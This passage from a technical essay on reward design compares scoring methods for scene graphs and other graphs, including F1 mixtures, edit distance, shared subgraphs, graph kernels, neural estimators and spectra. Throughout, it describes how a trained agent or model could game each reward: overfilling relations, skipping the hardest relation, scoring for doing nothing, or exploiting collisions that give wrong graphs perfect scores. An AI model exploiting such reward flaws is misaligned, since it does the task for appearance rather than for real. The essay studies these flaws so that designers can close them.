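$$R_{\text{rel}} = 3\,\text{recall} + \text{precision} + 2F_1 - (1-\text{precision})^2 ,$$

with strict one-to-one matching of relations. A perfect graph earns 6. Dividing by 6 gives 0.86 for EMPTY CUP, 0.79 for TWO CUPS and 0.58 for CLUTTERED. The mixture is thus more lenient towards clutter than F1 alone, because recall has the largest weight.

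The penalty creates a new problem for images whose reference contains no relations. Recall, precision and F1 are zero for these images whatever the model writes. An empty list earns 0 and any other list earns −1, so such images can only teach the model to write no relations. Makarov and colleagues removed them from training to keep the model from learning to do this for every image. These images made up 1.9% of the training photographs and 17% of the video frames selected for training. The researchers also removed them from the test sets, so the results don't show how the model handles a scene with no relations to report.

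The best evidence for the precision terms is an ablation that added parts of the reward one at a time. All versions started from the same model. Along with each video frame, the model received the graph it had written for the previous frame.

| Relation reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.194 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| Recall only | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.180 |
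| Recall, precision and F1 | 0.224 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| The same, with penalties | 0.295 | 0.202 | 0.227 |

The recall reward lowered precision by only about one percentage point. The drop was much milder than the collapse in *SpatialThinker*, perhaps because all the trained versions also divide their object scores by the larger of the two object counts, so surplus objects lower the score. The penalties raised precision the most, without lowering recall. They apply to unmatched objects as well as relations, so some of the gain may come from cleaner object lists.

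Precision is a poor measure when the reference is incomplete. *SGG-R3* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 11 objects per image in two standard datasets but only 4.8 and 5.6 annotated relations. Many true relations are missing from the reference, so a precision term penalizes a model for predicting them.

This may be one reason why recall-only rewards remain in use. *PSGAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) trains a model that can zoom in on parts of a photograph before it writes the graph. The accuracy term in the reward divides the number of matched relations by the number of reference relations, with no deduction for extra ones. The paper presents the extra relations as a strength, since one of its photographs has 20 objects and only five annotated relations. But it measures relations by recall, which doesn't show how many of the extra ones are true. The formula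 also counts matching predictions rather than the reference relations they match, so two slightly different boxes around the same person could earn credit twice for one relation unless the code prevents it.

A designer who writes a target graph by hand can do better, because they know why a relation is missing from it. They leave out "water on plate" because it is unwanted and "fork left of knife" because it follows from the other relations. If the perceiver reported "fork left of knife", a perfect table's F1 would fall to 0.91. The designer can list such harmless relations and have the matcher ignore them when it computes precision.

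### Skipping the relation that takes the most effort

Switching from recall to F1 discourages overfilling, but it also reduces the penalty for omissions. If the target has $n$ relations and the perceived graph contains all but one of them and nothing else, F1 is $2(n-1)/(2n-1)$. Completing the last relation therefore adds $1/(2n-1)$, compared with $1/n$ under recall. That is 0.11 compared with 0.2 for the five relations of the laid table, and 0.026 compared with 0.05 for a target with twenty. A designer who adds relations to the target to close gaps therefore also reduces the penalty for skipping any one of them.

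Suppose the table is complete except for the water, and a spill while pouring would ruin it and reduce the score to zero. Under recall, the robot gains by pouring only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Under F1, the threshold is 89%. A robot that pours successfully 85% of the time would therefore learn to pour under recall and to leave the cup empty under F1. Any penalty for pouring would raise both thresholds.

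Weights can correct this. If "water in cup" counts four times as much as each other relation, EMPTY CUP has a weighted recall of 0.5. But a table with water in the cup and everything else wrong also gets 0.5, so a large weight on one relation can give an agent reason to neglect the others.

A model that generates graphs needs about the same effort to write any relation, so the ones worth skipping are the hardest to get right, which are often rare types. In VG150, a standard dataset of annotated photographs, Feng and colleagues find that the 15 most common of 50 relation types make up 94.6% of the annotated relations, and the 20 rarest only 1.45%. A model that never used those 20 types would lose very little overall recall. Researchers therefore also report mean recall, which averages the recall for each relation type.

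### Credit for nearly right relations

A matcher can also give partial credit within a relation. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), which trains a model to describe changes between satellite images, scores a relation by the share of its three parts that match. If the target relation is "fork left of plate", "knife left of plate" gets two thirds of the credit, and the F1 of SWAPPED rises from 0.6 to 0.87. The reward also includes separate F1 scores for the sets of first objects, relation types and second objects. SWAPPED scores 1 on all three because every label occurs in the right kind of position. If the four scores had equal weight, SWAPPED would earn 0.97 and EMPTY CUP 0.87.

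The three rewards that Chen and colleagues compared for R1-SGG use similarity between labels instead. The exact version is

$$R_{\text{exact}} = \frac{\text{number of exact matches}}{|T|},$$

where an exact match needs three identical labels and sufficient overlap between the boxes. The relaxed version replaces the test for identical labels with the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. If $s_i$ is the similarity that the relaxed version gives to relation $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 if its boxes overlap enough and 0 otherwise, we can write it schematically as

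$$R_{\text{relaxed}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_i b_i\, s_i .$$

The soft version first pairs objects one to one, by label, overlap and distance. It then multiplies the similarities of the first object, the relation and the second object:

$$R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_i s_i^{\text{first}}\; s_i^{\text{relation}}\; s_i^{\text{second}} .$$

None of the three subtracts anything for surplus relations.

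Switching from the exact to the soft reward reduced overall recall by only about 8% in relative terms, but it cut mean recall by about half. Chen and colleagues attribute the exact reward's success to its agreement with the test metric. Another explanation is that soft credit favours common, general labels.

For example, suppose the model gives a 40% chance to "walking on" as the reference label, and 30% each to "standing on" and "running on". Suppose also that these three labels have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.8 to plain "on", which is never the reference label. With exact matching, "walking on" earns 0.4 on average and "on" earns nothing. With soft matching, "walking on" earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 and "on" earns 0.8, so the model gets the highest average reward by answering "on".

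This explanation fits the pattern better, because agreement with the metric doesn't by itself explain why rare types lost so much more than common ones. The relaxed reward also had the highest overall recall despite agreeing less closely with the test, though its lead of 0.3 percentage points may be noise. The explanations overlap, because the test requires exact labels and a reward for near-synonyms differs from it most where a rare label has a common near-synonym. Counting how often each label replaced a rare one would help to distinguish the explanations.

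Feng and colleagues provide further evidence that agreement with the metric is not the full explanation. They also use embedding similarity, but weight relation types from 1 (most common) to 3 (rarest). Compared with an ordinary recall reward, their reward raised overall recall on VG150 from 34.55% to 35.95% and mean recall from 13.94% to 14.78%. Recall on the 20 rarest types rose from 7.22% to 8.13%. So soft credit needn't suppress rare relations if the weights offset its bias toward common ones.

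However, the comparison doesn't isolate the weights, because the reward also has a term for groups of similar relations. That term multiplies the share of reference groups that the model covers by the ratio of predicted to reference relations in those groups. As published, the ratio has no upper limit, so a model can raise its reward by restating the same relation in near-synonyms. Feng and colleagues use F1 for object categories to discourage this kind of over-prediction, but their relation reward has no precision term. They interpret the growth in relations per image during reinforcement learning as deeper reasoning, but the uncapped ratio would encourage it too.

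## Scoring by edit distance and shared subgraphs

Recall, precision and F1 count relations one at a time and give no credit for objects as such. Graph edit distance compares the two graphs as wholes. It is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into the other, where each edit inserts, deletes or relabels an object or a relation. If every edit costs 1, the distance $d$ between the perceived graph $G_P$ and the target graph $G_T$ gives the score

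$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d(G_P, G_T)}{|G_P| + |G_T|},$$

where $|G|$ is the number of objects and relations in a graph, added together. Deleting the whole perceived graph and building the target from nothing would cost exactly $|G_P| + |G_T|$, so the score can't fall below 0. The laid table has six objects and five relations, so $|G_T| = 11$.

| State | Cheapest repair | Distance | $\lvert G_P\rvert + \lvert G_T\rvert$ | Similarity |
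|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | Add five relations | 5 | 17 | 0.71 |
| EMPTY CUP | Add "water in cup" | 1 | 21 | 0.95 |
| SWAPPED | Relabel two relations | 2 | 22 | 0.91 |
| TWO CUPS | Delete the second cup and its relation; add "water in cup" for the first | 3 | 23 | 0.87 |
| CLUTTERED | Delete fifteen relations | 15 | 37 | 0.59 |

TWO CUPS no longer counts as perfect, because edit distance always pairs objects one to one. But EMPTY CUP scores higher than SWAPPED, even though a guest can quickly switch the knife and fork back but can't drink from an empty cup.

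If relabelling counts as two edits, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, the similarity score equals $2M/(|G_P|+|G_T|)$, where $M$ is the number of objects and relations that match under the best one-to-one pairing. This is F1 with objects counted alongside relations. Edit distance that counts every operation, including relabelling, as one edit therefore differs from F1 by giving credit for objects and penalizing wrong labels less, and an agent can exploit both differences.

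### Credit for doing nothing

START scores 0.71 before the robot has moved anything, because the six objects are already in the room. Laying the whole table adds only 0.29. If each step carries a penalty of 0.01, that gain offsets the penalties only if the robot finishes in 29 steps or fewer. A robot that needs 40 steps gets more reward by standing still.

The last relation adds even less to the score than under F1. Filling the cup adds 1/21, or 0.048, which offsets the penalty for four steps. If a spill reduces the score to zero, pouring raises the robot's expected score only when it succeeds more than 95% of the time, compared with 89% under F1.

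The score for doing nothing rises if the target has more objects but the same number of relations. With twenty objects and five relations, it would be 0.89. A model that writes its own graph starts from zero because it has to produce the objects itself, but it earns the same 0.71 by listing the six objects with no relations.

The simplest remedy is to leave objects out of the score when the agent can't add or remove them. Another is to subtract the starting state's score and rescale, as *Back2Struct* does for blank images. EMPTY CUP then scores 0.84, SWAPPED 0.69, TWO CUPS 0.56 and CLUTTERED 0. The whole job is now worth 100 steps instead of 29, but rescaling doesn't fix the ranking, and EMPTY CUP still scores higher than SWAPPED.

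One advantage of counting objects is that it discourages overfilling from the beginning. Under F1, a model with no correct relations yet raises its expected score with any guess, however unlikely. When objects are included and relabelling is weighted at 2, a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds half the current similarity. At START, that threshold is 35%.

### Edit costs decide which errors are cheap

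Unit costs can also make spilling the water score higher than leaving it alone. Suppose the robot misses the cup and pours the water onto the table behind it. The perceived graph now contains "water behind cup" where the target has "water in cup". Changing that label takes one edit, as does adding the missing relation to EMPTY CUP. But the perceived graph has one more relation than EMPTY CUP, so the denominator grows to 22 and the similarity is 21/22 = 0.955, compared with 0.952 for EMPTY CUP.

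The margin is tiny for a robot, but a model that writes its own graph can gain it on every pair of objects. When the model can detect that two objects are related but not how, it scores higher by writing any relation than by writing none. Raising the relabelling penalty to 2 removes this incentive. The spilled water then scores 0.91, well below EMPTY CUP, and SWAPPED drops from 0.91 to 0.82.

Horst Bunke, a computer scientist at the University of Bern, worked out much of the theory of edit costs in the 1990s. He worked in pattern recognition, where a program might compare a scanned symbol with a library of known ones. In *Error-Tolerant Graph Matching*, he gives two small graphs whose best match depends on the edit costs. The first has nodes labelled X, X and Y. The second has nodes labelled X, X, Y and Z, and its Z has the same relations to the two Xs as the Y in the first graph.

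- If every edit costs 1, the cheapest match pairs Y with Z, since their relations agree. The distance is 4.
- If relabelling a node costs 3, the cheapest match pairs Y with Y and relabels two relations. The distance is 5.
- If relabelling a node or a relation costs 7, it is cheapest to leave Y unmatched. The distance is 9.

The edit costs therefore determine whether an object's identity or its position counts for more. If a fork lies where the knife should be, the costs determine whether the matcher treats it as a misplaced fork or a mislabeled knife.

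Bunke describes a convention in which likelier errors typically have lower edit costs. Designers of rewards should be wary of it. The convention makes sense in recognition, where errors come from noise and a program should overlook common distortions. But training selects the errors a policy makes, so a low cost for a common error also reduces the penalty when the policy learns to produce that error. Costs in a reward should instead reflect how much an error harms the true goal. If the detector often confuses cups with glasses and either would do, the designer can merge the two labels and keep the cost of a wrong object high.

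Bunke also noted that designers set edit costs by intuition, since no automatic procedure could derive them from samples. Researchers have since developed methods that learn these costs from examples of correct pairings. Such methods learn which objects correspond, but not how much a missing fork matters to the dinner.

A designer can penalize missing objects more than surplus ones, or the reverse, without changing which objects the matcher pairs. *Error correcting graph matching* (Bunke, 1999) shows that for any set of edit costs, infinitely many others give the same best match for every pair of graphs. Roughly, the best match depends on the ratios between costs, and the costs of inserting and deleting objects enter only through their sum. If inserting a missing object has a cost of 1.5 and deleting a surplus one has a cost of 0.5, including the edits to their relations, then swapping the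 two costs leaves every pairing unchanged. But the penalty for a missing fork goes from three times that for a surplus fork to a third of it.

### An early reward based on edit distance

Chen and colleagues used edit distance as a training reward in 2020. Their model receives an image's scene graph and an instruction such as "remove big cube to the right of purple object". It writes a short program that edits the graph, and the reward depends on the edit distance between the result and the target image's graph. Inserting or deleting an object adds 1 to the distance, changing one of its four attributes (colour, shape, size and material) adds 1/4, and changing a relation adds 1/16. The reward is 1 minus the distance, with negative values set to zero.

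One missing object is penalized as much as sixteen wrong relations. On the laid table, EMPTY CUP would score 0.94 and TWO CUPS would score 0, because the penalty for deleting the surplus cup cancels the whole reward. A perfectly laid table with a spare cup at the far end would also score 0.

The model can also get a reward for doing nothing. If the instruction is to change one attribute of an object, leaving the graph unchanged lowers the reward by 1/4, to 0.75. Even so, the model retrieved the right image for 98.4% of queries with the graded reward, compared with 95.4% with an all-or-nothing reward, and did better on all five query types.

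This is evidence for partial credit, unlike the results for R1-SGG, where the strict reward did better than the soft one. One likely reason is that a correct program takes the model no more effort than a wrong one, so nothing offsets the extra 0.25 for getting the edit right. For a robot that has to carry a full cup, the added effort could offset the extra reward. The model had also learned from 300 annotated programs before reinforcement learning began, so it could already write some correct ones.

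In the simpler of the two datasets, if a program adds an object without giving its colour, the object gets a wildcard that matches any colour. This is reasonable for a request like "add small cube". But a program that left out a colour the user had asked for would get the same wildcard and lose no reward. The model probably seldom did this, since it found the right image for 99.7% of additions.

### Shared subgraphs

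A designer who doesn't want to choose edit costs can instead measure how much the two graphs have in common. The maximum common induced subgraph is the largest set of objects that occurs in both graphs with the same labels and exactly the same relations among its members. Bunke's score is the number of objects in this subgraph divided by the number in the larger graph.

In START, the mat, fork, knife and cup form such a set, because the target has no relations among these four objects either, so the score is 4/6. EMPTY CUP gets 5/6, since leaving out the water removes the only disagreement. SWAPPED also gets 5/6, because leaving out the plate removes both of its wrong relations. TWO CUPS gets 5/7, because it has seven objects.

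| State | Edit distance, unit costs | Edit distance, relabelling at 2 | Costs of Chen and colleagues | Shared subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| EMPTY CUP | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SWAPPED | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| TWO CUPS | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.71 |
| CLUTTERED | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.17 to 0.67 |

CLUTTERED has a range because the size of the common subgraph depends on which objects the fifteen extra relations connect. The range assumes at most one relation in each direction between any two objects. If every pair of objects has an extra relation, no pair matches the target and the common subgraph contains only one object. If the extra relations are concentrated on a few objects, the common subgraph can contain four.

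An agent could exploit this. Once one relation of the plate is wrong, further mistakes with the plate don't lower the score further, because the matcher has already left it out. A robot that has put the fork on the wrong side loses no more reward by putting the knife on the wrong side too.

The score also moves in jumps. If the robot starts from START and completes the five relations in the order of the target list, the number of shared objects goes 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6. Putting the plate on the mat and placing the fork both earn nothing. The edit-distance score with unit costs rises at every step (0.71, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90, 0.95, 1), so it gives a learner more feedback.

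It would be wrong to think that the shared-subgraph score has no edit costs. Bunke (1997), in *On a Relation between Graph Edit Distance and Maximum Common Subgraph*, shows that it is equivalent to edit distance under one particular set of costs. Inserting or deleting an object costs 1, the relations attached to it come and go for free, and relabelling is forbidden. If $|V|$ is the number of objects in a graph and $m$ the number in the common subgraph, then

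$$d = |V_P| + |V_T| - 2m .$$

For EMPTY CUP this gives 6 + 6 − 10 = 2, the cost of deleting the water and inserting it again with its proper relation. Bunke later extended the result to any edit costs for which deleting and inserting an object has a lower cost than relabelling an object or a relation. The score is therefore robust to the exact costs, which he counts as an advantage. But a designer who uses the score as a reward cannot make the water matter more than the fork.

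Bunke's distance, which is 1 minus this score, limits how much high-scoring graphs can differ from each other. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two states is at most the sum of their distances to a third. Two tables that each score 0.9 against the target must therefore have a similarity of at least 0.8 to each other. This limit applies only to differences that the graphs record, so it doesn't help with the cracked plate.

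### When the solver gets the distance wrong

Everything so far assumes that the matcher finds the minimum edit distance, which can be hard. Zeng, Tung and colleagues note that computing graph edit distance is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graphs. Finding the largest common subgraph is also NP-hard.

This hardly matters for a single place setting. There are 13,327 ways to pair six objects with six others if any of them can be left unpaired, and a computer can try them all. With twenty objects on each side, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ complete pairings alone. Exact solvers avoid checking most of these, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case, so designers with large graphs use approximations. It then matters whether the approximation is too high or too low.

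Riesen and Bunke (2009), in *Approximate Graph Edit Distance Computation by means of Bipartite Graph Matching*, introduced an approximation that works in three steps:

1. For every perceived object and every target object, estimate the cost of pairing them, using their labels and the relations directly attached to them. Do the same for deleting or inserting each object.
2. Find the assignment of objects with the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm does this in polynomial time.
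3. List all the edits that this assignment requires in the full graphs, and add up their costs.

The listed edits turn one graph into the other, so their total can't be lower than the true distance. It can be higher, because step 2 considers each object's relations separately and may choose pairings that don't fit together. In *Combining Bipartite Graph Matching and Beam Search for Graph Edit Distance Approximation*, Riesen, Fischer and Bunke (2014) measured an average excess of 12.68% for graphs of molecules, 6.38% for fingerprints and 2.98% for symbols from technical drawings. They found that a few wrong pairings often caused the excess, so they added a search that swaps pairings and keeps the five best assignments at each stage. This cut the averages to 1.93%, 0.61% and 0.49%.

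If the solver overestimates the distance, the similarity score is too low, so no state can score higher than it would under exact matching. This is the safer direction of error for a reward, but it can still mislead the agent, because the state that scores too low may be the correct one.

For example, a table laid for two might have twelve objects and ten relations. The two forks have the same label and the same kind of relation, so nothing in step 2 favors either pairing. If it pairs the plates correctly but crosses the forks, a perfect table appears to need four edits and scores 40/44 = 0.91. A table with one empty cup, for which the solver happens to pair everything correctly, scores 42/43 = 0.98. Which table scores higher may depend on the arbitrary order in which the perceiver lists the forks.

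Lower bounds on the distance instead overstate similarity. *Computing Upper and Lower Bounds of Graph Edit Distance in Cubic Time* (Riesen, Fischer and Bunke, 2014) shows that a reformulated version of the same method also yields a lower bound. Using such a bound as a reward is dangerous. Suppose the target is six chairs in one ring, each next to two others, and the agent makes two rings of three. Every chair is still next to exactly two others, so a bound that compares only each chair's own relations is 0, and the agent gets full marks. The true distance is 4, because two relations must be removed and two added, and the true similarity is 20/24 = 0.83.

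It makes sense to compute both a lower and an upper bound on the edit distance and base the reward on the upper bound. Where the bounds are far apart, the matcher can take extra time to compute the distance exactly.

Learned estimators can overestimate or underestimate the exact edit distance. In *Estimating Graph Edit Distance Using Lower and Upper Bounds of Bipartite Approximations*, Riesen, Fischer and Bunke (2015) fitted a regression that predicts the exact distance from the two bounds. Its estimates were more accurate than either bound, but an estimate between the bounds can be too high or too low.

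Neural networks now do the same job more accurately on average than non-neural methods, but *GRAIL* (2025) lists several weaknesses. Most of these networks output a distance without the edits that produce it, and they generalise poorly from one dataset to another. The few that predict the edits must be trained on exact solutions, which are available only for graphs of about ten nodes.

Poor generalisation is a particular problem for a reward, because training the agent changes which states it produces. An estimator that is accurate on its own training data may overrate an arrangement missing from that data. This is an inference from how such estimators behave elsewhere, as direct evidence of policies exploiting learned edit distances is scarce.

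A designer can guard against inflated scores by rewarding only similarity backed by a valid list of edits. *Scaling Graph Similarity Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains that some learned methods recover such a list from a predicted pairing of nodes. The total cost of those edits is an upper bound on the distance, however bad the prediction was, so the solver's errors can't raise the reward above what the exact distance would give. Other learned methods provide no such bound. An auditor can also use the list to see exactly which errors lowered a state's score. The safeguard has fairly small drawbacks, which are some loss of accuracy and the need to build, for each pair of graphs, a matrix comparing every node of one with every node of the other.

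### Training on a tree edit distance

For trees with a fixed order of branches, an algorithm can compute the exact edit distance in polynomial time. A table in a document is such a tree, with rows that contain cells. Parsing tables is therefore a useful test of edit distance as a reward, because any failure comes from the measure and not from errors in computing it.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, ran this test. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, to convert pictures of tables into Markdown, a plain-text format, and compared three rewards:

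- Tree-Edit-Distance Similarity (TEDS), which is 1 minus the tree edit distance divided by the size of the larger tree. It compares the written table with a reference and never uses the picture.
- The similarity between embeddings of the original picture and of the rendered output, computed with DINO, a neural network for images.
- A trained judge, called Visual-ERM, which compares the two pictures and lists the differences.

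The judge computes a kind of edit distance on the rendered picture, weighting each difference by how much harm it could do. A difference has a severity of 1 if it barely affects reading, 2 if someone would have to correct it, and 3 if it could seriously mislead. The severities are added up and divided by the largest sum in the batch, and the reward falls as the result rises. Output that renders earns a separate point.

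To train the judge, Liu and colleagues collected 340,000 pairs of pictures of tables, charts and drawings. They made the faulty versions by inserting errors into correct code and by having a weaker model attempt the task. GPT-5-mini labelled the differences within each pair.

The table below gives the results on three benchmarks. "Structure only" is TEDS computed without the cell contents. The average uses 100 minus the text edit distance, so that higher is better for every score in it.

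| Measure | Before training | Tree edit distance | Image embedding | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench: TEDS | 78.9 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 81.4 |
| OmniDocBench: structure only | 83.9 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 86.3 |
| OmniDocBench: text edit distance (lower is better) | 23.2 | 31.6 | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5: TEDS | 72.7 | 73.0 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| OmniDocBench v1.5: structure only | 77.2 | 76.6 | 67.4 | 80.4 |
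| OmniDocBench v1.5: text edit distance (lower is better) | 26.9 | 35.3 | 37.9 | 24.2 |
| olmOCRBench, tables | 75.3 | 78.6 | 71.7 | 78.1 |
| **Average** | **76.8** | **74.8** | **65.3** | **79.5** |

The tree reward lowered the average by two points. Liu and colleagues report that the reward rose steadily during training while TEDS on the benchmarks barely improved, and they interpret this as the model exploiting a measure that does not use the picture. In one of their examples, an output table had a TEDS of 0.92 despite errors in both its header hierarchy and the numbers in its cells.

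But the fall comes entirely from text edit distance, which got worse by 8.4 points on both versions of OmniDocBench. The average of the other five measures rose slightly, from 77.6 to 78.1, and the score on olmOCRBench rose by 3.3 points, more than it did with the judge. Text edit distance also penalises output that renders correctly but uses different markup, so some of the loss may come from a change of format rather than more mistakes. The tree reward may have taught the model little and changed how it writes, which would explain these numbers at least as well as the model having learned to cheat.

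The embedding reward did far more damage on tables, where scores fell on every measure. Liu and colleagues say this is because tables depend on precise text and layout, and DINO's embeddings capture small changes in these poorly. In one of their examples, a chart had a DINO similarity above 0.99 even though its colour bar, y-axis and bubble positions were wrong.

Yet the same reward helped when the task was to write Python code that reproduces a chart. Starting from the same model, it raised the average score from 69.6 to 76.1, while the judge raised it to 78.0. Part of this gain probably comes from code that runs more often. On the more direct of the two chart tasks, the share of programs that ran rose from 82.2% to 90.8% with the embedding reward. A second model, already specially trained to write such code, improved from 67.4 to 72.5 with embeddings and to 77.5 with the judge.

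On vector drawings, the embedding reward slightly lowered the specially trained model's score, from 87.9 to 86.3, while the judge raised it to 91.6. With the embedding reward, similarity according to CLIP, itself an embedding, rose from 92.5 to 92.7, but pixel-level similarity fell from 81.1 to 76.9.

So a reward that misses the same kinds of error on every task can help on one and hurt on another. A plausible reason is that a model can learn from a coarse measure while it still makes many gross errors. Once those are gone, or if small errors matter most from the start, the model has little left to learn from the measure and training can drift. The results for charts and drawings fit this explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately.

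The judge did better than the alternatives on all three tasks, and it kept its advantage on tables under two design changes. The average was 79.0 without the separate point for rendering and 78.6 with a judge trained only on tables. The judge also ran quickly, with a training step taking 0.17 hours, compared with 0.15 for the tree reward and 0.24 for DINO, which had to process each picture in many patches. The comparison favours the judge in one respect, because it had been trained on a large set of labelled errors and the other two rewards had not.

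On a test set of 298 faulty tables, the judge's lists of errors had an F1 of only 56.4% under strict matching, so it missed or invented many errors. It was better at estimating the total severity of the errors in each table, with a correlation of 0.75 with the reference totals. This accuracy was evidently enough to improve the model over one training run, but a longer run would give the model more chances to find the errors that the judge overlooks.

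## Scoring by graph kernels and spectra

Some matchers avoid edit distance's slow search for the best pairing of objects by reducing each graph to a list of numbers, such as how often each label occurs, and comparing the lists. This is fast, but two different graphs can have the same list, and the wrong graph then scores a perfect 1. We call this a collision, and it can't happen with exact edit distance.

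Many of these measures are graph kernels. If $\phi_i(G)$ is the $i$th number in the list for graph $G$, the kernel and the similarity score are

$$k(G,H) = \sum_i \phi_i(G)\,\phi_i(H), \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{k(G_P,G_T)}{\sqrt{k(G_P,G_P)\;k(G_T,G_T)}} .$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 1 whenever they are proportional.

### Counting labels

The simplest list counts the labels of objects and relations. The laid table and SWAPPED both have one each of six objects and five relation types, so SWAPPED scores 1, compared with 0.91 under edit distance with unit costs. *Metric Graph Kernels via the Tropical Torelli Map* (2025) notes that a kernel counting only edge labels is the fastest of those it compares but can't capture how a graph is connected.

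The cosine also makes it easy to score well by overfilling. Suppose CLUTTERED has three extra relations of each type, and the matcher only counts the relations of each type. The lists are then (4, 4, 4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which are proportional, so CLUTTERED scores 1. Taking the smaller and larger count for each type, then dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones, gives 5/20 = 0.25.

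*On RKHS Choices for Assessing Graph Generators via Kernel Stein Statistics* (2022) uses a finer list, which counts each combination of a relation's label and the labels at its two ends. This separates SWAPPED from the target. But if the matcher counts nothing else, TWO CUPS still scores 1, as it did under F1.

Counting node labels works fairly well for classifying graphs, but that doesn't show it is safe as a reward. *Graph Kernels* (2020) ranked kernels by classification performance, and counting node labels had a mean rank of 6.74, not far behind the 5.04 of a leading method (lower is better). The graphs came from existing data sets, and no policy had been adjusting them to raise the score.

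### The Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure

That leading method is the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernels*, built from a 1968 test of whether two graphs are the same. It works in rounds:

1. Each object starts with its own label. Count the labels.
2. For each object, collect the labels of its neighbours, sort them, and add them to the object's own label.
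3. Replace each distinct combination with a short new label, using the same replacements in both graphs.
4. Count the new labels, and repeat from step 2.

The kernel adds up the matches from all rounds. For the laid table, we also record the type and direction of each relation in step 2. After one round, the fork's label is "fork, left of plate" in the target and "fork, right of plate" in SWAPPED. The labels of the knife and plate also differ, but those of the mat, cup and water match. SWAPPED therefore has six matches at the start and three after one round, so it scores 9/12 = 0.75.

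| State | Label counts | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| EMPTY CUP | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| SWAPPED | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| TWO CUPS | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| CLUTTERED | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.39 |

(The ranges for CLUTTERED depend on the types of the extra relations and the objects they connect.)

Each round spreads an error to the neighbours of the objects involved, so a mistake at a well-connected object lowers the score more. SWAPPED scores below EMPTY CUP because its errors involve the plate, which has four relations, while the water has only one, a difference unrelated to what the guest needs.

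The new labels must record the relation types. Shervashidze and colleagues define the procedure for graphs whose edges have no labels or directions, and mention the extension to edge labels in a footnote. In the basic version, the fork's new label is just "fork, next to plate" in both graphs, and SWAPPED scores 1 after any number of rounds.

If every object has a different label and the matcher records relations in full, one round of relabeling rules out collisions, because the new labels together list the whole graph.

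### One ring or two

Suppose a robot has to cable six identical network switches into one ring, so that every switch can reach every other even if one cable fails. Three switches are in one room and three in the next, so the ring needs two cables through the wall. The robot could instead connect the switches in each room into a ring of three, with no cable through the wall.

As with the six chairs, each object's neighbours look the same in both layouts, so all six switches get the same new label in every round. The two small rings score 1, although no message can get from one room to the other. Edit distance would give them 0.83. The wrong layout is an exploit because it gets the full score and saves drilling through a wall.

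The problem also affects graphs other than rings. According to *Graph Kernels* (2019), several established kernels, including this one, can't distinguish connected graphs from disconnected ones. If the goal is one connected network, the designer should test for that directly. A program can do this quickly by starting at one switch and following the cables to check whether it reaches the other five.

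Giving each switch its own label removes the collision, but two small rings can then outscore a single ring that works just as well as the target. Suppose the target ring runs A, B, C, D, E, F. After one round, the two small rings ABC and DEF score 0.67, because B and E still have the same neighbours as in the target. The single ring A, C, E, B, F, D scores only 0.5, because none of its switches keep their target neighbours.

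### Graph neural networks

A learned similarity measure can have the same limitation. In a message-passing network, the most common kind of graph neural network, each layer updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours, much like a Weisfeiler-Lehman round. *Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* (2026) describes how researchers use the Weisfeiler-Lehman test to measure what these networks can distinguish. If the test can't separate two graphs, a standard message-passing network gives both the same output whatever its weights, so more training wouldn't help it tell one ring from two.

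*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) notes that networks can approximate any function on graphs of limited size if every node also gets random numbers. But fresh random numbers in a reward could give the same state a different score each time it is evaluated.

A network can tell two graphs apart and still give them almost identical outputs, so telling them apart isn't enough for a useful reward. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) argues that networks should also preserve the distances between graphs. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, show that networks can fail badly at this for molecules, which are graphs of atoms and bonds. They measured the difference between two molecules as the total weight of the bonds that must be deleted to leave only a shared structure.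 A graph network called CheMeleon gave a similarity of 0.994 to two molecules that differed by more than 50, and 0.494 to two that differed by only 4.

### Spectra

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. The graph's adjacency spectrum is the list of eigenvalues of $A$, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Ax = \lambda x$ has a nonzero solution $x$. Such a solution assigns a number to each node so that the numbers on its neighbours add up to $\lambda$ times its own.

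In a star with one centre and four points, assigning 2 to the centre and 1 to each point gives $\lambda = 2$, since the centre's neighbours add up to 4 and each point's only neighbour has 2. Changing the centre to −2 gives $\lambda = -2$. The other three eigenvalues are 0, and their solutions have 0 at the centre and numbers at the points that add up to 0.

For a square plus an isolated node, assigning 1 to every corner and 0 to the isolated node gives $\lambda = 2$. Alternating 1 and −1 around the square gives $\lambda = -2$, and the remaining eigenvalues are 0. Both graphs have the spectrum 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, so a spectral matcher gives the second graph a perfect score when the target is the star. If the target was a router connected to four computers, a network with one device disconnected would get a perfect score.

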